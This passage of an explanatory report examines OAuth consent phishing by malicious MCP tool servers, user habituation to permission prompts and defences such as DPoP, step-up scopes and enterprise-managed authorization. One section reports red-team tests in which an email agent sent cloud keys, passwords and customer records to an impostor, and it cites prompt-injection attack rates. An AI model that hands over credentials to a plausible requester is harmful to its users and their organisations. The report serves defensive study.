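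Each participant saw one of seven versions of the address bar. Six used colour or layout to draw attention to the real domain, but none made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. In the most distinctive version, which set `tinyurl.com` apart at the left of the bar, 32% of participants gave an odd-looking address as a reason for discomfort, compared with 23% for Chrome's normal display. With only 124 to 137 people per version, the survey could have missed a modest benefit, though the researchers thought a large one unlikely.

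The same team also tested whether a company's name works better than a web address. At the time, Chrome displayed the verified legal name of some sites' owners beside the address. In January 2019 the team hid the name from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of browsers in each group. People submitted forms and filled in card details about as often without the name as with it. This suggests that safeguards that rely on users noticing when something is missing, such as a "verified" badge, may not work well.

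A familiar page may distract people from the address. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, therefore left out the page. They gave 94 people a list of up to 19 addresses and asked which site each one led to. Participants were right about 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the deceptive ones, and some tricks worked much better than others:

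| Type of address | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real address, unaltered | 93.0% |
| Misspelled name | 69.8% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 52.7% |
| Familiar name before an `@` sign | 32.1% |
| Familiar name as a subdomain | 31.1% |
| Long chain of subdomains | 25.8% |

Forty participants saw the addresses with the aids browsers use, including a darker host name and Punycode for mixed alphabets. They got 61.1% right, against 56.1% for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps partly because the highlighting covered the whole host name, so with a deceptive subdomain it emphasised the familiar name as well as the real domain.

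People also overestimated their skill. All but three of the 94 said that "I know how to read a URL" was mostly or very true of them.

A consent prompt falls somewhere between these two experiments. The page has not loaded yet, so the user sees no familiar logo that could distract them. But the prompt includes a message from the server, and a mention of Google there can be as reassuring as a logo.

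### Full address or domain only?

Google also tried hiding most of the address. Chromium Blog's *Helping people spot the spoofs* (2020) announced a trial in which Chrome showed some users only a site's main domain. The team also ran laboratory tests and surveys, according to PortSwigger's *Grand omnibox experiment failed to hit the mark*. Google dropped the idea in June 2021. Emily Stark, an engineer on the Chrome team, wrote that the experiment "didn't move relevant security metrics" (quoted in CIO Africa's *Google Abandons URL Shortening In Chrome*).

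Where users have to judge a site's identity, Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* still recommend leaving out everything after the host name, because an attacker can fill that part with misleading text. MCP requires clients to show the full address, which makes sense for a server's link because the rest of the address may name the permissions requested. A client can follow both by printing the domain on its own line, with the full address underneath.

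However, neither layout is likely to stop many attacks. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers interrupt the user with a warning when an address looks suspicious, because redesigned warnings about faulty certificates had led fewer people to click through. MCP requires clients to display the address but only recommends warnings. The browser studies suggest that warnings are at least as important as displaying the address.

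Better reading would not help at all against a malicious server that uses its own domain, as the calendar tool does.

### Understanding what a request allows

To stop the calendar tool, the user has to notice that it is requesting access to mail and decide that this is too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar decision with 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and expenses. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them.

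One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's actions. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce on social media that the user was travelling. Twelve let it read the user's recent bank transactions to help with the trip's budget, and twelve let it read private messages.

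The bank request most resembles consent phishing because it asks for private data and gives a reason that fits the task. About a third of the group approved it, even though the prompt described it in plain language. People could well do worse on a real consent page, where the permission may be one line in an all-or-nothing list. However, no real bank accounts were at risk, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

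Another 35 people first set a general rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when a request appeared. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything case by case. Yan warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Setting rules may also have made people feel protected.

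*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on Android phones, which also found that users paid limited attention to permissions and had a limited understanding of them. Neither Yan's simulation nor the browser studies used a real OAuth consent page or tested whether people later remember which applications they have approved. A user who has forgotten the calendar tool is unlikely to remove its access.

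### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. If the first fifty approval prompts were harmless, a user learns that it is almost always safe to click "Approve" without reading them.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own diligence. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

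Of the participants, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. A login link that appears during a task that plainly needs an account fits neither description.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of user attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code, and once per session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

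Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% would need a very large correction to amount to good protection.

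Yan's participants did much better, probably because they saw only 18 prompts, described in everyday words, and had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take. Anthropic's testers had to spot a bad command among many technical ones. A URL-mode prompt is rare and could be as readable as Yan's. But if a client shows it in the same box as other approval requests, users may click through it out of habit.

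The habit also forms over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people reviewing code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. But reviewers might have learned which jobs to give an agent, so part of the rise could reflect better work rather than weaker scrutiny.

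An attacker can deliberately create a habit of approving requests. Shen and colleagues describe a compromised server that sends harmless requests all day until the user approves them without thinking, and then sends a malicious one.

Some users turn off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do. Some reports involved both. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

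### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. These figures don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, although people often quote them as proof.

Suppose a fraction *d* of requests is dangerous. A user wrongly refuses a fraction *f* of the harmless requests and wrongly approves a fraction *m* of the dangerous ones. Then:

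`approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d × m`

When dangerous requests are rare, a user's approval rate mostly measures how often they refuse harmless requests, and is almost no help in judging whether they would notice an attack. If one request in 200 is dangerous and a user refuses 2.5% of the harmless ones, their approval rate is 97.0% when they catch every dangerous request and 97.5% when they catch none.

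Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything automatically. But a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach.

To measure attention, researchers have to insert requests they know to be bad, as Anthropic's vendor and Yan did, and count how many people refuse. They also have to count refusals of good requests, because otherwise a user who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

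How confident users feel does not reliably show whether they would notice a malicious request. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw AI agents were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have revealed the fault. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let the most through.

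### An experiment on URL-mode prompts

In a useful experiment, participants would use an AI application for a week or two, with test accounts that contain realistic mail and files. Most login links would be legitimate, but at a random point each participant would receive one malicious request of a randomly chosen kind: a link with a deceptive subdomain, a request unrelated to the task, or a link to a genuine consent page that includes one permission the task doesn't need.

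The researchers would also vary the prompt. Some participants would see the full address as plain text, some would see it with the domain highlighted, and some would also get a warning. They should also randomize the number of earlier prompts each participant sees, which would avoid the weakness in Anthropic's comparison of early and late refusals.

The researchers would record clicking "Open" and granting access on the consent page as separate failures, because a user who clicks can still refuse access. They would also record refusals of legitimate logins and ask participants a month later which applications still had access to their accounts.

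If 13.6% of people noticed the attack with a plain prompt, such a study would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 20%. An AI company could recruit that many far more easily than a university.

### When an agent answers the request

Agents increasingly work with nobody watching, and some can click through a login themselves. In June 2026 the security company Varonis tested how such an agent copes with phishing. It set up an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy to handle a Gmail inbox full of invented business data, and ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each test used two sets of instructions. One covered only productivity, and the other also told the agent to beware of phishing and verify senders. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) reports these results:

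| What the agent received | What it did | Did the security instructions help? |
|---|---|---|
| An email from "Dan", the team lead, at an outside Gmail address, asking for staging credentials during an emergency | Searched the mailbox and sent AWS keys, database passwords and SSH access | No |
| A casual request for the latest customer export | Sent the records of 247 customers | No |
| An offer of a $100 gift card | Opened the false site and entered invented details, then recognised the phishing | Yes, it refused immediately |
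| A request to log in to a timesheet application through Google's real login | Inspected the redirect URI, visited the site, judged it suspicious and stopped before granting consent | It stopped either way |

The last test is the closest to an attack by a malicious tool server. The agent read the redirect URI, which few users would do, but it identified the attack by visiting the site and finding it suspicious. A working calendar tool with a proper website might well have passed this check. The visit was also risky, and a client that inspected a server's link this way before asking the user would break MCP's ban on prefetching.

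The first two tests are more worrying for tool servers because the agent complied when given a plausible work-related reason, and a malicious server can take such a reason from the tool call. Varonis concludes that agents are better than people at spotting technical deception and worse at noticing that a colleague is behaving oddly. The four cases fit this conclusion, but Varonis tested no people and does not say how often it repeated each scenario. Newer models have since replaced both models it used.

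Recent agents are good at resisting commands hidden in web pages and tool results. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, with goals that included credential phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with automated review switched on, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its own automated reviewer. But Varonis treats a believable request from an impostor as a different problem, because the agent has to find out who is asking, and filtering commands out of the data does not help with that.

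An agent on a phone may have even less information to judge by. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes a test in which a false permission window appears at the third step of a task. The agent receives only a screenshot and a description of the screen's elements, so it cannot tell the false window from a real one. *CredLeakBench* (2026) pairs each phishing page with a legitimate page that differs only in its address, which lets researchers measure both leaked credentials and needless refusals. Studies of human users could use the same design.

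MCP requires the user's consent before a client opens a link, so an agent's approval is not enough, however good its judgement. If the user is away, the client should decline the request or hold it until they return. A model can still screen requests and refuse the bad ones, since refusing does not need the user's consent. Varonis similarly recommends that agents pause for human approval before they forward credentials or contact somebody new. The person may click "Approve" out of habit, but these pauses would be much rarer than a coding agent's approval prompts.

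### Why ask at all?

Prompts stop some attacks. In Yan's study, people who decided case by case blocked more than half of the excessive actions and few of the necessary ones. Without a prompt, even attentive users might have no chance to refuse.

Even a low rate of refusal hinders an attacker who wants many victims. If each user has a 13.6% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of ten users notices is 77%, assuming they decide independently. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found after many prompts, that chance is still 40%. An attacker also has to wait until somebody is there to answer, which slows an attack that could otherwise run overnight.

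The client can record each decision the user makes. Shen and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter. Such a log would help a company find everyone who opened a malicious server's link, but it would not show whether they understood the request, so it is poor evidence for blaming them.

A user who finds a request suspicious and clicks "Decline" protects only their own account. The server can keep sending requests to other users, who depend on someone to pass on the warning. A client could put a "Report this server" button beside "Decline", although MCP's rules for URL mode don't require one.

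## What limits the damage after a user approves the wrong request?

Many users will approve a request they should have refused, so it matters how much an attacker can do with the approval. The calendar tool that also asks for access to mail is hard for any safeguard to handle. Its operator registered it with Google, the right person logged in, and Google issued the token to the program that requested it. Because nothing was stolen, measures that work well against theft may not help at all.

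### Asking for less

A token with fewer permissions can do less damage if misused. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub tool server to which users granted blanket access. Its tools could read and write every repository, and malicious or compromised tools used that access to copy private content into public repositories. A token for one repository would have limited the leak to that repository.

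MCP lets a client collect permissions gradually. The client starts with a few low-risk ones. When a tool call needs more, the tool server rejects it with an HTTP 403 error that names what is missing:

`WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"`

The client then sends the user back to the authorization server, gets a new token and retries the call, a process called step-up authorization. Besides a less valuable token, the expected benefits listed in Model Context Protocol include logs that show which operation each permission was for and fewer users abandoning the consent page, because its list of permissions is shorter.

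However, each step-up interrupts the user, and people who see frequent prompts learn to approve them without reading. Servers may therefore request related permissions together, or even include ones that will probably be needed soon. Permissions also accumulate, because at each step-up the client is supposed to request all its earlier permissions along with the new ones. After a few weeks, the token may be as broad as one that covered everything from the start.

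The client has little basis for refusing permissions. If the server's first error doesn't specify any, the client requests every permission in the server's published list, because a general-purpose client can't determine what each one is for. MCP's guidance is that servers should keep that list short, so limiting what the client requests is left to the server.

None of this limits the calendar tool. Step-up authorization applies to the client's login to the tool server, but Google issues the dangerous token. The tool server chooses what access to request in the Google login, so a malicious server can request more access.

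Google could still grant less than the tool requested. A consent page that lets the user untick mail would help only if the user notices the extra permission. A limit on what unknown applications can access would work even if the user doesn't notice, but it would also block a legitimate new tool that has a good reason to read mail.

### Tokens that expire or need a key

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens. For public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, it also requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens, so that each one works only once. If a thief copies a refresh token, either the thief or the program will eventually present a token that the other has already used. The authorization server can't tell which is the thief, but it can cancel the whole series of tokens and make the user log in again.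 But if the user has stopped using the program, no token is presented twice, and the thief can keep renewing access.

The NSA criticised the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for not requiring any management of tokens over their lifetime. That criticism is too strong for the current revision, which has a rule on token rotation but still only recommends short lifetimes. Existing tool servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens", according to the MCP roadmap.

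Refresh token rotation detects theft when two parties use copies of the same token, so it can't help here, where the calendar tool's operator holds the only copy. If Google issued only a one-hour access token, the user would have to log in every hour and the assistant couldn't work overnight. The attacker would still have an hour, far longer than the intruder needed to copy Cloudflare's support cases.

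A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, defined a standard way to do this:

1. The program generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof. This is a short message, signed with the private key, that contains the public key and the address and method of the request.
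3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key, `SHA-256(public key)`.
4. With every later request, the program sends the token and a fresh proof. The service checks the signature, computes the fingerprint of the key in the proof and compares it with the one tied to the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new DPoP proof without the private key, and an old proof works only for the URL and HTTP method it was created for. DPoP helps less if the thief breaks into the machine that stores both the token and the key. Special hardware can stop the thief from copying the key, but they might still use it while they have access to the machine.

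DPoP doesn't stop the calendar tool, because the tool's server would generate the key pair itself and could sign a valid proof for every request.

DPoP has been an internet standard since 2023, but its version for the Model Context Protocol was still unfinished in August 2026, when the protocol's plans included completing it and encouraging adoption. The program, the authorization server and the service all need new code to use DPoP, and the program has to protect its key and sign every request. DPoP is worthwhile protection against leaks like the Salesloft theft, provided the thief doesn't get the keys too.

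### Deciding who may ask

An organisation can decide in advance which tool servers its staff may use. The NSA advises choosing maintained projects, reviewing their code under the strictest process available and listing the approved ones in an internal registry. Organisations should also keep an inventory of every server they run and regularly scan their networks for unauthorised ones.

If the client enforces a list of approved tools and the calendar tool isn't on it, the tool can't request credentials, so the user has no request to approve. But the attacker may be able to fool the reviewer too, because the calendar tool works as advertised and the reviewer can't inspect code that runs on the attacker's machines.

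The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing traffic, which could block connections to unlisted servers. Filtering would not reveal what an approved server does with its Google token, because the server's requests to Google do not pass through the company's network.

Approved lists make employees wait for reviews before they can use a tool, and a useful tool from a small developer may never get reviewed. Someone using an AI application at home usually has nobody to maintain a list for them.

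Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which would make it harder to disguise or alter an approved tool. The provider signs each tool's definition, including its name, description, inputs and permissions. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key and, as Fogel also recommends, asks for approval again if the definition changes.

With ETDI, an impostor could not sign a tool as PayPal without PayPal's private key. But the calendar tool doesn't impersonate anyone, so its operator can validly sign an accurate description with their own key. A definition can also include a hash of the interface behind the tool, so that changing the interface requires a new version. However, the operator can still start copying mail without changing the interface.

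Bhatt and colleagues published code showing that ETDI is feasible, but no measurements of how many attacks it stops. They acknowledge that developers would have to manage keys, that the checks add delay, and that users would see more approval prompts. One arrangement in the design also conflicts with MCP's ban on token passthrough. The AI application obtains a user's token from a provider such as Google and gives it to the tool server, which forwards it to the tool.

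A client can also check the domain of a login link against a list, for instance with a hook in Claude Code. A list containing only approved servers' connect pages would block the calendar tool's link, but if the list includes `accounts.google.com`, the tool could pass the check by linking straight to Google.

Authorization servers can apply similar checks to the applications that request access. The Model Context Protocol suggests accepting Client ID Metadata Documents only from trusted domains, or considering a domain's reputation and age. Such rules make it harder for a new application to connect without prior arrangement. A minimum domain age also delays honest start-ups, and attackers can get around it by buying an old domain.

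For work accounts, the third-party service can offer a stronger control. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace let administrators restrict which applications employees may connect. An employee who logs in through the calendar tool then reaches a page that requires an administrator's approval, and the tool server gets no token. The restriction applies whichever AI application opened the link, and even if the link came by email. The NSA's guidance omits this setting, a notable gap in advice for organisations.

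Administrators then become the better target, as the CoPhish research showed. An administrator can often approve an application for the whole organisation, so one mistaken approval may expose everyone. Reviews also take time, and an employee who doesn't want to wait may paste an API key into the tool server's page. The administrator never sees a request if the service lets employees create their own keys, and personal accounts have no administrator.

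### Logging in without a consent page

Some organisations can now remove the consent page altogether. Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an optional MCP extension that gives the decision to the organisation's identity provider, the service that handles its employees' logins. The procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* has four steps:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application with their work account.
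2. The application asks the identity provider for a grant to use a particular tool server.
3. The identity provider checks the organisation's rules, such as which groups may use that server. If they allow it, the identity provider issues a signed statement that identifies the employee.
4. The application exchanges this statement for an access token at the tool server's authorization server.

The extension became stable in June 2026. The Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first identity provider to support it, with Claude and Visual Studio Code among the first clients. Tool servers from seven companies, including Asana, Figma and Supabase, also supported it. The extension is off by default and, according to the project, is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server all work together.

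The underlying grant was still a draft in May 2026. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) recommend it only for programs that can store a secret securely. Other programs should still send the user to a consent page.

The extension addresses repeated consent prompts, a common complaint from organisations using MCP. Employees no longer have to connect each server by hand, and they are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. If approved servers no longer show consent pages, employees may also pay more attention to the few that remain, though nobody appears to have tested this.

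The extension doesn't necessarily block the calendar tool, because it covers only the client's login to the tool server. Anthropic explains that it doesn't apply to servers that require no login. The calendar tool could accept calls from anyone and then send a URL-mode request for access to Google. Parecki and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications is invisible to the identity provider, so this one would be too. An organisation that uses the extension therefore still needs a list of approved servers and administrators to approve new applications at Google.

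The second login is unnecessary when a company's server gives access to accounts with that company, as Asana's does. For a server that needs an account elsewhere, the draft allows the identity provider to issue a separate grant for the other service, but that service would first have to accept such grants.

InfoQ (2026) describes the extension as moving the authorization decision from each employee and each server to the identity provider. The tool server's authorization server still decides which permissions to grant, but it relies on the identity provider to identify the user. If an administrator approves a malicious server by mistake, everyone in the chosen groups can be connected to it at their next login, without a prompt that an alert employee could refuse. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could approve such a server deliberately.

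Small errors in checking the signed statements can also be serious. In a beta feature, Claude issues the statements instead of the customer's identity provider. Each customer has its own issuer address, which differs from the others only in its last part. Anthropic warns that a service that checks only the domain would let in other customers' users.

### Taking the access back

The attacker may still have access after the user changes their password, because the token works without the password. Services handle this differently. Google cancels refresh tokens that cover Gmail when the password changes, but a token for the calendar alone can survive. The safest course is to remove the application in the account's security settings.

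| What the user does | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the tool server from the AI application | New tool calls and new requests from the server | The server's own access to the account |
| Changes the password | Logins with the old password | Access already granted to applications |
| Removes the application in the account's security settings | The grant and its refresh token | At some services, the current access token until it expires |
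| Revokes an API key | Use of that key | Use of any other key the attacker has |

A victim of the calendar tool should first remove its access at Google, then remove the tool server from the AI application so that it can't request access again at the next tool call. The victim should also check other accounts, because anyone who can read the victim's mail can read the password-reset links sent there.

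Broad permissions make revocation harder. If one token supports many tasks, revoking it interrupts all of them, so an organisation may hesitate while the attacker still has access. With several narrower tokens, the organisation could revoke only the suspicious one.

Central management makes revocation quicker, but it may not end access immediately. The Model Context Protocol documentation says revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. But Anthropic says that when an organisation removes a user from Claude, Claude stops signing new statements for that user, while existing access tokens stay valid until they expire. If tokens last an hour, a removed employee could keep access for up to an hour. Short token lifetimes cause almost no inconvenience, because Claude renews the tokens without involving the user.

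Somebody has to notice the misuse before they can stop it. NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and sending the logs to the organisation's security monitoring. Many MCP implementations record very little or nothing. Even a complete log of tool calls would list only what the user asked the calendar tool to do, because the tool copies the mail by contacting Google directly. The evidence of the copying is in Google's records.

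An organisation should watch the third-party service's audit log for new grants of access, especially ones that don't fit the application's purpose, such as mail access for a calendar tool. Large exports and activity from unfamiliar network addresses are also warning signs. The tool server's own log is poor evidence, because the attacker controls it.

A log that records the exact parameters of every call can also capture API keys that users typed into forms, so organisations should remove these keys before storing the log.
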